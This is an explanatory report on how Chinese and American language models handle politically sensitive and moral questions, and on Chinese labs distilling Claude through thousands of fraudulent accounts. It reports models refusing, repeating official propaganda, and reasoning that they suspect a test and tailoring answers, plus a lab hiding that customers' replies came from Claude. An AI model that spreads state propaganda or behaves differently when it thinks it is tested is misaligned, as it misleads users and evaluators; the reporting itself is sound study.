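Two weeks later, testers at the American company Vals AI reached a less alarming conclusion. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that Vals put hundreds of open questions to Chinese, American and other models, and that some Chinese models criticised Beijing quite bluntly. Asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and others had documented the violations extensively. The two studies are broadly compatible, because even the least balanced model in Aleph Alpha's test gave a balanced answer about one time in six, so anyone who asks hundreds of questions will get many frank replies.

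Aleph Alpha and Ozerov both found that models from different laboratories avoid sensitive subjects in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, and Ozerov also found a high refusal rate in DeepSeek's latest model. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position instead. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, describes a similar division among hosted chatbots. When asked about China's place in the organisation's press freedom index, DeepSeek apologised and said it could not answer. Qwen gave the ranking but added that the government guarantees freedom of expression, and Ernie called the organisation a "Western political instrument".

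According to *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, refuses questions about Tiananmen, repeats the official position on Taiwan, Xinjiang and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, and changes the subject when asked about Xi Jinping. The difference may be because Beijing wants people to hear its position on Taiwan but prefers silence about the 1989 killings.

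DeepSeek's models refuse more often than they used to. R1 hardly ever refused outright, but V4 Pro refuses most of the time. This is an exception to the general shift from refusals to official-line answers suggested by BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate in 2023 and the low rates that Vals found in most Chinese models in 2026. The refusal quota in China's national standard might have pushed DeepSeek in this direction, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba and Moonshot offer chatbots in China under the same standard.

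Users can recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but an official-line answer looks like an ordinary one, and someone who knows little about Xinjiang may not realise that anything is missing. When Lin asked his Qwen2 in Chinese about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found locked in a hut in 2022, the answer described a woman of the 1930s who escaped an arranged marriage. He learned that this was false only because he asked Claude to check it.

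### Language, stated location and software

Most tests find more censorship in Chinese than in English. BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* reports that Qwen2.5 72B was "quite compliant" with SpeechMap's 50 requests in English but answered only about half in Chinese. Vals tested models in English, Russian, Spanish, and Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Most models gave the answers most favourable to China in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland. Answers in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable.

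Qwen2 was an exception in Lin's study, refusing over 80% fewer questions in Chinese than in English. That did not make it more open, since in Chinese it called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie". Counting only refusals would have made this look like an improvement. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* also found Qwen more evasive in English than in Chinese or Danish, but the finding rests on one question, whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens the country's security.

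Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking and what that person expects. To test this, Vals added a standing instruction saying that the model was working inside a company in a particular country. Chinese models generally became less favourable to Beijing when the instruction mentioned the United States, and some became more favourable when it mentioned mainland China. The same weights can therefore score differently in two tests with identical questions.

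The software around a model also affects its answers. Vals ran Chinese models inside two coding agents, programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Refusals and official-line answers both typically became less common. One possible reason is that developers train political answers mostly on ordinary chat, which looks quite unlike an agent's long technical instructions. If so, measurements in a chat window may exaggerate the censorship that a programmer who uses Qwen through an agent will encounter. But Vals also found that some models insert official wording, such as terms implying that Taiwan belongs to China, into routine work, where users are unlikely to check for it.

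### When American and European models repeat official claims

Some American models also give answers more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Researchers cited by Fortune (2026) asked American models the same political questions in both languages and compared the answers. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, the figure should be around 50%. These percentages show how often the Chinese-language answer was more favourable, not by how much. Ozerov found that the gap between languages was much larger in Chinese models than in American ones.

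American models sometimes repeat specific official Chinese claims. Ozerov lists OpenAI's most recent image generator among those that use Beijing's terms for Taiwan in routine tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of Aleph Alpha's questions, well above the Chinese models but well below the French model Mistral Small, at 92%. Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 took the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen, but Jarvis AI treats that explanation as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, not a proven cause.

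Although one Mistral model scored well, another did badly when asked in Chinese. For *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) collected more than 4,400 answers in French, English and Chinese from models that European companies offer. When he asked Mistral Medium in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, it denied that they existed in 69 of 70 answers. It never denied them in French or English, but he had only ten answers in those languages. American models denied the camps in two of 138 answers. He also tested GLM, a Chinese model, through Mistral's service. It gave propaganda or a refusal 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% in English, so hosting it in Europe had not removed its censorship.

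Reluctance to criticise governments is not specific to China either. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* found that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that restrict such speech, compared with 14% for countries that permit it.

Chinese models should therefore be compared with a baseline above zero. If one of them repeats an official claim in Chinese 20% of the time, part of that rate could reflect a tendency it shares with American models. This is less of a concern for R1's results on Naseh and colleagues' prompts, because they filtered out questions that the American models had flagged.

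### How scoring changes the rankings

Vals scores answers from −1 (least favourable to Beijing) to +1 (most favourable), with mixed answers counted as 0. Readers can choose whether to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out, and this choice can reverse the order of two models. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, Model A refuses about as often as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in Aleph Alpha's test, and Model B almost always answers.

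| Of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 66 | 2 |
| Official-line answers | 20 | 50 |
| Critical answers | 10 | 30 |
| Mixed answers | 4 | 18 |
| **Average score, refusals as 0** | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| **Average score, refusals as +1** | +0.76 | +0.22 |
| **Average score, refusals left out** | +0.29 | +0.20 |

When refusals count as 0, Model A looks like the more neutral of the two, although it answers only a third of the questions. Under either of the other rules, it looks more favourable to Beijing. Counting refusals as 0 suits someone worried about propaganda, since a refusal doesn't spread any, but +1 is better for someone worried about censorship, because the Chinese government wants silence about 1989.

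Aleph Alpha avoids this choice by reporting the share of balanced answers, but its measure does not distinguish a polite refusal from a page of slogans. Pan and Xu's refusal rate does not include answers that repeat the official line. Their accuracy measure catches some of these answers, but not those that state the basic facts and then defend the government.

The question format also affects the results. When Vals limited models to yes or no answers, some scores changed substantially, and the models' reasoning showed much more often that they suspected a test and were trying to work out the expected response. Vals also counts any agreement with an official position as leaning towards China, even if the position is true, so a model that correctly credits China with a large reduction in extreme poverty could get the same +1 as one that denies the camps in Xinjiang.

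## How the models answer ordinary moral questions

None of the 31 risks in China's chatbot standard concerns divorce, abortion or euthanasia, so developers have been fairly free to choose how their models answer questions on these topics. The main evidence on the models' answers comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, which David Haslett and colleagues published in December 2025. They gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of about 6,200 people in the two countries.

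### The surveys and the models

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The statements cover care for others, equality, reward in proportion to merit, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people.

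The researchers took 19 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, a large international poll. For each question, respondents rate an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers had answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Ernie 4.5 and GLM-4-Plus. The American ones came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers gave each model both surveys in English and in Chinese, with a standing instruction that said it was Chinese, said it was American, or gave no nationality. They ran each survey 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and persona, then averaged the 20 ratings for each item.

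### How the study measures likeness

A respondent's ratings form a list of numbers, 36 for one survey and 19 for the other. The researchers compared a model's list, a, with a person's list, b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The result is 1 when the two lists are exactly proportional and −1 when they are exact opposites. But some people and some models give high ratings to everything, and that habit can distort the comparison. The researchers therefore standardised each list first, subtracting the respondent's own average from every rating and dividing by the spread of the ratings. (The division does not affect the cosine.)

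Here is an example with invented ratings of four actions:

| Action | Model | American | Chinese person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Homosexuality | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Parents beating children | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Subtracting the averages gives (3, 3, −3, −3) for the model, (3, 1, −1, −3) for the American and (2, −1, 1, −2) for the Chinese person. The model's similarity is 24 / (6 × 4.47) = 0.89 to the American and 6 / (6 × 3.16) = 0.32 to the Chinese person. With the raw ratings, the similarities would have been 0.97 and 0.83, and the model would have looked much like both people.

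Standardising the ratings makes the cosine equal to an ordinary correlation. It depends on which actions a respondent finds worse than others, not on how strict the respondent is overall. A model that rated every action two points higher than an American did would still have a cosine of 1 with that American.

### Nearer to Americans, wherever the model was made

On the World Values Survey items, models' similarity to Chinese respondents averaged 0.30 lower than their similarity to American respondents. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Models were also closer to Americans on the moral questionnaire, where the model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

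Prompting in Chinese moved the models' answers somewhat closer to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey items, matching the survey's language to the respondent's nationality raised similarity by 0.042, matching the persona raised it by 0.038, and matching the model's country of origin raised it by only 0.008. Switching from English to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese respondents and also moves it away from Americans, so it narrows the gap between the model's similarity to each group by about 0.08. Replacing an American persona with a Chinese one narrows the gap by about as much. The paper's word "slightly" understates this a bit, but the models remained closer to Americans even with both changes. Telling an American model that it was Chinese worked slightly better than telling a Chinese model the same thing.

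To see which questions accounted for the result, the researchers removed items and recalculated. On the moral questionnaire, removing the statements about care reduced the gap by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and the models rated these statements higher than any others, while Chinese people gave them average ratings. Removing the statements about authority or loyalty widened the gap.

On the World Values Survey, the questions that contributed most to the gap were those on homosexuality (0.028), corporal punishment (0.025), casual sex (0.019) and taking government benefits one is not entitled to (0.018). The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents, and less accepting of corporal punishment and benefit fraud. The questions on abortion and divorce had smaller effects in the same direction. No single question accounted for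 more than about a tenth of the gap, so the finding does not depend on one contentious subject. Chinese models, if anything, rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did.

### How far the result goes

The paper concludes that all twenty models answered more like Americans, but only the moral questionnaire supports this for every model. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Ernie 4.5 refused some World Values Survey questions, including the one on abortion, all 20 times they were asked, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis of that survey. Some of these models answered when given a persona, which raised the number of models compared to 17 and did not change the pattern. Three of the five models that refused are American, so reluctance to take a moral position is not unique to Chinese models.

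People within one country differ so much that the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. A model could therefore look somewhat American on the moral questionnaire just by giving typical Chinese answers. The researchers checked for this and found that each of the twenty models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did.

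The study also doesn't show how the models answer questions about democracy or military rule. The World Values Survey includes questions on political regimes and security, but it lacks Chinese answers to some of them, and the researchers used only the 19 ethical questions. "American-like" therefore refers here only to personal and social morality.

The models' answers were closer to those of one nationality than the other, but did not closely match those of most individuals in either. Across all the languages and personas, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.43 on the World Values Survey items and 0.21 on the moral questionnaire.

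### Why other studies found collectivist Chinese models

Several studies had instead concluded that Chinese models put more weight on the group and American models on the individual. Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies measured values.

Models differ in how they use rating scales. In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested four Chinese and four American models with a questionnaire from leadership research that scores societies on nine dimensions. They then asked each model 900 open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit, and had a panel of four models rate the written answers. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 7, for four of the nine dimensions.

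| Dimension | Rating scale: Chinese models | Rating scale: American models | Written answers: Chinese models | Written answers: American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective sharing of resources and action | 5.08 | 3.83 | 4.84 | 4.59 |
| Loyalty to family and organisation | 4.65 | 3.28 | 5.10 | 4.51 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 4.70 | 3.41 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Gender equality | 4.23 | 3.77 | 6.23 | 6.83 |

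On the rating scale, the Chinese models scored much higher than the American ones on collectivism, and higher on the other eight dimensions too, including both acceptance of hierarchy and gender equality. GLM-4 averaged more than 5 on all nine. Karinshak and colleagues concluded that some models tend to give high ratings whatever the question. The standardising step in the later study removes this tendency, which is probably one reason it found so little difference between the two countries' models.

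In the written answers, the gap on collective sharing fell from 1.25 points to 0.26, but the gap on family and organisational loyalty was still 0.59. Some individual answers also differed clearly. For example, when the models had to choose between giving a bonus mark to each student who filled in a form and giving one to the whole class if enough students did, all four American models rewarded individuals and three of the four Chinese models chose the class. The exact size of the remaining gap is uncertain because the scoring formula subtracts 0.37 from any answer in Chinese to match human ratings, and this adjustment is larger than the gap on collective sharing. On gender equality, even the Chinese models' score of 6.23 was much nearer to the survey's score for American people (5.06) than to that for Chinese people (3.68).

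Another difficulty is that a questionnaire written for people may lead a model to talk about being a machine. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 40 short portraits based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Respondents rate how similar they are to the person in each portrait, typically someone with a goal such as being in charge. DeepSeek-R1 identified less with power and achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini did, as one would expect of a model with collectivist values. Segerer had also predicted that it would identify more with kindness and concern for others, but it did not.

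R1's explanations suggest a simpler reason for the low scores, which is that R1 didn't think the question applied to it. It replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal wish to impress anyone, but it decided that its developers' evaluations were a sort of success and chose "a little like me". The statistical result is also fragile, since the interval around the estimated effect of −2.08 runs from −5.28 to −0.10, almost to zero.

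Older models were also less reliable. For *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024), Liu, Zhu and colleagues wrote 472 dilemmas in Chinese with ChatGPT's help and gave them to ChatGLM2, Ernie, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. They linked each option to moral principles and used each model's choices to rank those principles. Public safety and social order came near the top of Ernie's ranking, while respect for individual wishes ranked highly for GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The researchers also surveyed 30 Chinese university students, whose choices were closest to those of the two American models, but whose ranking of principles was closest to ChatGLM's.

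That mixed result is weak evidence of national values. The ranking left out choices that a model marked as uncertain, and ChatGLM was uncertain about 43% of its choices. When asked in two ways whether something was immoral, ChatGLM gave consistent answers 58% of the time and Ernie 53%, compared with 84% for GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that Chinese culture's preference for moderation might explain why the Chinese models were less certain. But ChatGLM2 had only 6 billion parameters, and its uncertainty could just as well come from weak comprehension. The study had no American respondents, so it could not test whether any model's answers were closer to Americans'.

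The most recent of these studies, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. For example, the American models agreed that governments should ban unpaid internships, and the Chinese models did not. The paper concludes that models reflect the values of the countries that made them. However, its main comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups gave different answers, so it would show a contrast even if the groups agreed about almost everything else.

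On the full set of statements, the national pattern mostly disappears. DeepSeek was about as opposed to hierarchy as the American models and was the most favourable of the four to enjoying life. Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's answers do not match survey findings about Chinese people, though they think Qwen's do. Yet when all the models answered in English, Qwen's average scores were closer to GPT-4.1's than to DeepSeek's on all six cultural dimensions in the study. On long-term orientation, each Chinese model had the same score as an American one: Qwen and GPT-4.1 scored 0.18, while DeepSeek and Llama scored 1.09.

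Chinese models may still have some collectivist leanings. *LLM-GLOBE* found a difference in loyalty to family and organisation in both ratings and written answers, and it may well be real. But the difference is modest, and the models tested are now more than two years old.

### Newer and larger comparisons

Research from 2026 mostly supports the claim that Chinese and American models resemble each other, but gives less support to the claim that their shared values are American.

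*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 models on 625 scenarios and compared them with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten value dimensions. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range and did not resemble any country. Most were further from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. Part of that distance may come from the method, since the people answered survey questions and the models responded to scenarios.

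The researchers also sorted people into five broad types and matched each model to one. DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all matched a fairly rare type that values novelty, influence and independence. ByteDance's Doubao, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched a more conventional type, so the models did not split by country.

The two studies are compatible, because the models' answers can be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's and still be far from both. "American-like" is a fair description when the only alternative is "Chinese-like", but a typical American holds many views that neither ChatGPT nor Qwen would express.

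Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, made models choose the worse of two wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and an offence against something sacred. Averaged over all the choices, GPT-5.2 and Gemini ranked the seven kinds of wrong in the same order, with physical harm as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. DeepSeek's ranking differed only in that the second and third places were swapped.

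The models are much less consistent than their averages suggest. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on six sets of dilemmas, and in 26 of the 30 cases, reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or left no consistent ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. DeepSeek's choices fitted a consistent order in 9 of 12 tests, but in each of those it followed the order less than 90% of the time on at least one pair. GPT-5.2 followed a consistent order at least 90% of the time on every pair in six tests. Models choosing at random would be unlikely to end up with such similar averages, so these models do seem to share a tendency, but it is too weak to predict what DeepSeek will say about a particular dilemma.

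This matters less for *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, because its models rated items one at a time, not in pairs. But that study also relied on averages, and a stable average rating over 20 attempts doesn't mean a user will get the same advice twice.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* compared models' moral ratings in nine languages to test the hypothesis that they differ most between languages whose speakers live under very different institutions. Danish and Chinese had the largest institutional difference, but the models' ratings in the two languages were almost identical. Five of the six models were American, so this is better evidence about the effect of asking moral questions in Chinese than about Chinese models.

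Chinese developers' models seem to know Chinese culture well, even when they rate casual sex much as an American would. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*, found that Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, generally did better than American ones on questions about Chinese history, literature and poetry.

### Survey answers and conversation

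All the findings from rating scales and forced choices depend on the assumption that questionnaire answers are related to behaviour. This works tolerably well for people, but the evidence for it in language models is poor. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews that evidence. In one study of open-weight models, the median correlation between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and the values in its free-text responses to situations was 0.04, practically none. Another study found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task.

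The multiple-choice format can also make answers unreliable. In one experiment, GPT-4 picked the same answer position up to 92% of the time, regardless of which option was there. In another, covering 43 models, survey answers looked close to random once researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options. However, one group found that models were fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

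Comparisons between models are more reliable than individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios that each had two reasonable options, and varied the topic and the role that the model played. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language and the amount of randomness in the answers. Scores changed by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. The finding that Chinese and American models answer alike is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how individualist Qwen is.

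The most natural test would be to ask the models for advice. Jeripity Venkata did this with family and workplace dilemmas, but only for Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. On a five-point scale, their advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than surveys of the users' countries. For users from the same country, Claude's advice became more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini's became more individualist, and GPT-5.4's showed no clear change.

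Running the same dilemmas through DeepSeek and Qwen would show whether a Chinese user who asks about an arranged marriage gets the same encouragement to decide for herself. The nearest evidence is the written answers in *LLM-GLOBE*, where Chinese and American models differed significantly on seven of the nine dimensions. The Chinese models gave more weight to loyalty to family and organisation. The American models scored higher on kindness and generosity, where the gap was largest, at about one point on the seven-point scale.

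## The case that the American-like values were copied from American models

One explanation for the survey results is that Chinese developers trained their models on answers from ChatGPT and Claude, and the models picked up the values along with the skills. There is now very good evidence that Chinese developers trained on answers from American models, but much weaker evidence that the values came from that training.

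The argument starts from distillation, in which one model is trained on another's replies. Suppose a Chinese developer collects Claude's reply to a woman whose parents want her to turn down a job abroad. The developer wants the reply's clear structure and fluent prose, but the reply also treats the decision as hers, suggests that she talk to her parents and avoids telling her what to do. A model trained on it learns both the prose and the advice. After enough such replies, the model should have Claude's tone, habits of refusal and moral judgements, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

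*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) argues that student models learn such behaviour as well as skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made a similar argument about Chinese models in a November 2026 report with the House select committee on China, warning that a company adopting a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". The committees also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If they are right on both points, some of the priorities in Qwen and DeepSeek should be American.

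Copying could also explain why the Chinese models resemble American ones on subjects such as divorce but not on Tiananmen. A developer would have to replace the American model's answers on subjects that Chinese regulators care about, but it would have little reason to pay for new answers about divorce.

### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which was the first public clue of copying. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer got this answer in five of eight attempts, according to Neowin. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a columnist who got the same answer in early 2025 called it all the proof he needed.

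A model naming OpenAI as its maker is weak evidence of copying. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) explains that this can happen just because the model's training text mentions OpenAI so often. Neowin points out that Google's Gemini-Pro has identified itself as Baidu's chatbot Wenxin when asked in Chinese, yet few people would conclude that Google had copied Baidu.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested more systematically whether automatically generated trick prompts could get models to misstate who made them. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, and the open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

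Another result from the same study makes these answers harder to interpret. The base versions of three Qwen2.5 models claimed a false identity in 17% to 21% of attempts, while the finished assistants almost never did. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, claimed one in 29%. Lee and colleagues take the higher rates in base models as a sign of more distillation. A simpler explanation is that developers have not yet trained a base model to give its own name, so it gives the name of a famous chatbot.

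Tests of newer models provide similar evidence. Krishna and Jain asked 16 models questions about their identity, hidden inside stories, puzzles and images. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed to be another company's model in 82% of conversations, and Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 74%. The rate was 14% in the next version of Qwen, and it fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi. Yet Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into both of these Qwen generations. A developer can evidently train a model to identify itself correctly and still continue distilling, so a model that gives the right name may still have been distilled from an American one.

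Lee and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Gemini 3.88, Claude 3.74 and Doubao 3.72. This is better evidence of copying than a model giving the wrong name for itself, because two of the Chinese models resembled GPT-4o nearly as much as its earlier version did. But the questions covered reasoning, mathematics and general instructions, and two models can produce the same proof without either learning it from the other.

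### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused the company of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had tricked its service into revealing reasoning that is normally hidden from users.

Anthropic gave far more detail on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

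| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding by agents, tool use and coordination of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Agents' reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Under 1% | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, "censorship-safe" alternatives to sensitive queries |

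Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account metadata and similar traces, and linked DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

MiniMax and Moonshot accounted for about 99% of the traffic and mostly asked for help with coding and agents. DeepSeek sent far fewer requests, but two of the things it asked for bear more directly on values.

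### Claude as a grader

DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of marking criteria. Anthropic says this made Claude work as a reward model, the part of reinforcement learning that scores the answers of the model being trained. A model trained this way learns from Claude's scores and need not see any of Claude's writing.

Even a slight preference in the grader can have a large effect. If training fully maximises the score minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds between two answers a and b become:

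π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)] × exp{[r(x, a) − r(x, b)] / β}

Suppose the student is equally likely to tell the woman with the job offer to decide for herself or to defer to her parents. Claude scores the first answer 0.8 and the second 0.6, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of the first answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability goes from 50% to 88%. (The numbers are invented, and real training stops well short of this ideal.)

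Whether anything like this happened depends on what the rubrics covered, and Anthropic did not publish them. A grader has far more discretion with a criterion such as "shows good judgement" than with one such as "gives the correct final number".

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, doubts that the grading had much effect. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he wrote that DeepSeek appeared to be trying out some rubrics, and that it was very unlikely to have used Claude as a live grader during training because its access was spread over so many accounts. Later in 2026, in *How distillation is used today*, he added that model graders are "messy" and would not help much. His argument is about capability, but a noisy grader that adds little to a model's mathematics could still push the model's advice in one direction if the grader's errors average out while its scores consistently favor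 one kind of advice.

### Claude and the censorship

DeepSeek also had Claude produce what Anthropic calls "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", on subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help build its political censorship.

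Anthropic gave no examples, so it is unclear whether Claude rewrote the questions or answered them inoffensively. Inoffensive answers could be used directly in post-training. Rewritten questions might help a model distinguish forbidden questions from similar permissible ones, as China's official test requires, though this use is speculation.

What a student model learns depends heavily on what its developer asks the teacher to write, not only on the teacher's values. Claude will talk about Chinese dissidents, but it will also write text that avoids the subject when a customer asks, and a student trained on that text learns to avoid it too.

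The political requests were probably a small part of DeepSeek's work on censorship. The 150,000 exchanges also included the reasoning and grading requests, and Lambert calls the political ones "minor stuff". Anthropic did not say when they were made. R1 was already censoring heavily in January 2025, so the requests may have come too late to affect it.

### The accusations of June to November 2026

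In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In the letter, which Reuters also saw, Anthropic described the campaign as the largest known attack of its kind on the company (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

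Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. They called distillation the "critical core" of model development at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Their list of what DeepSeek took includes legal work and agents, but also question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities". Alibaba took customer service dialogue and character creation, among other things. Training material for a coach or a customer service agent is much more likely than code to contain advice about how people should behave.

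The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used four Claude models, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. This list is unreliable for R1, because none of the four Claude models existed when R1 came out in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until that September. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3.

Anthropic published new figures the same month, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It accused seven laboratories and gave counts for five of them:

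| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Lambert predicted in February that using Claude would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, because 150,000 exchanges was little more than an experiment. DeepSeek's traffic to Claude over two weeks in July was about 80 times as large, so his reasoning no longer applies.

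Some of the newer traffic came from the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed customers the replies as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the replies for training. DeepSeek did something similar with requests from people who used its models through coding tools. Zhipu and Xiaomi, like DeepSeek before them, used Claude to judge answers.

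Reuters then examined what Chinese researchers had written, reviewing more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

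The Alibaba paper is some of the best evidence for copying because it comes from the developer rather than a rival. It also describes training material for several languages, which is more likely than programming tasks to include everyday advice.

### Replies from China

TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond publicly when Anthropic first accused them. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the state-run Global Times. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

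Chinese officials defended distillation more than they denied it. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told American officials that it is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters in the story carried by AsiaOne. After the September advisory, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said that developers everywhere use distillation to let models learn from one another, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the advisory provided no evidence and that the ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models.

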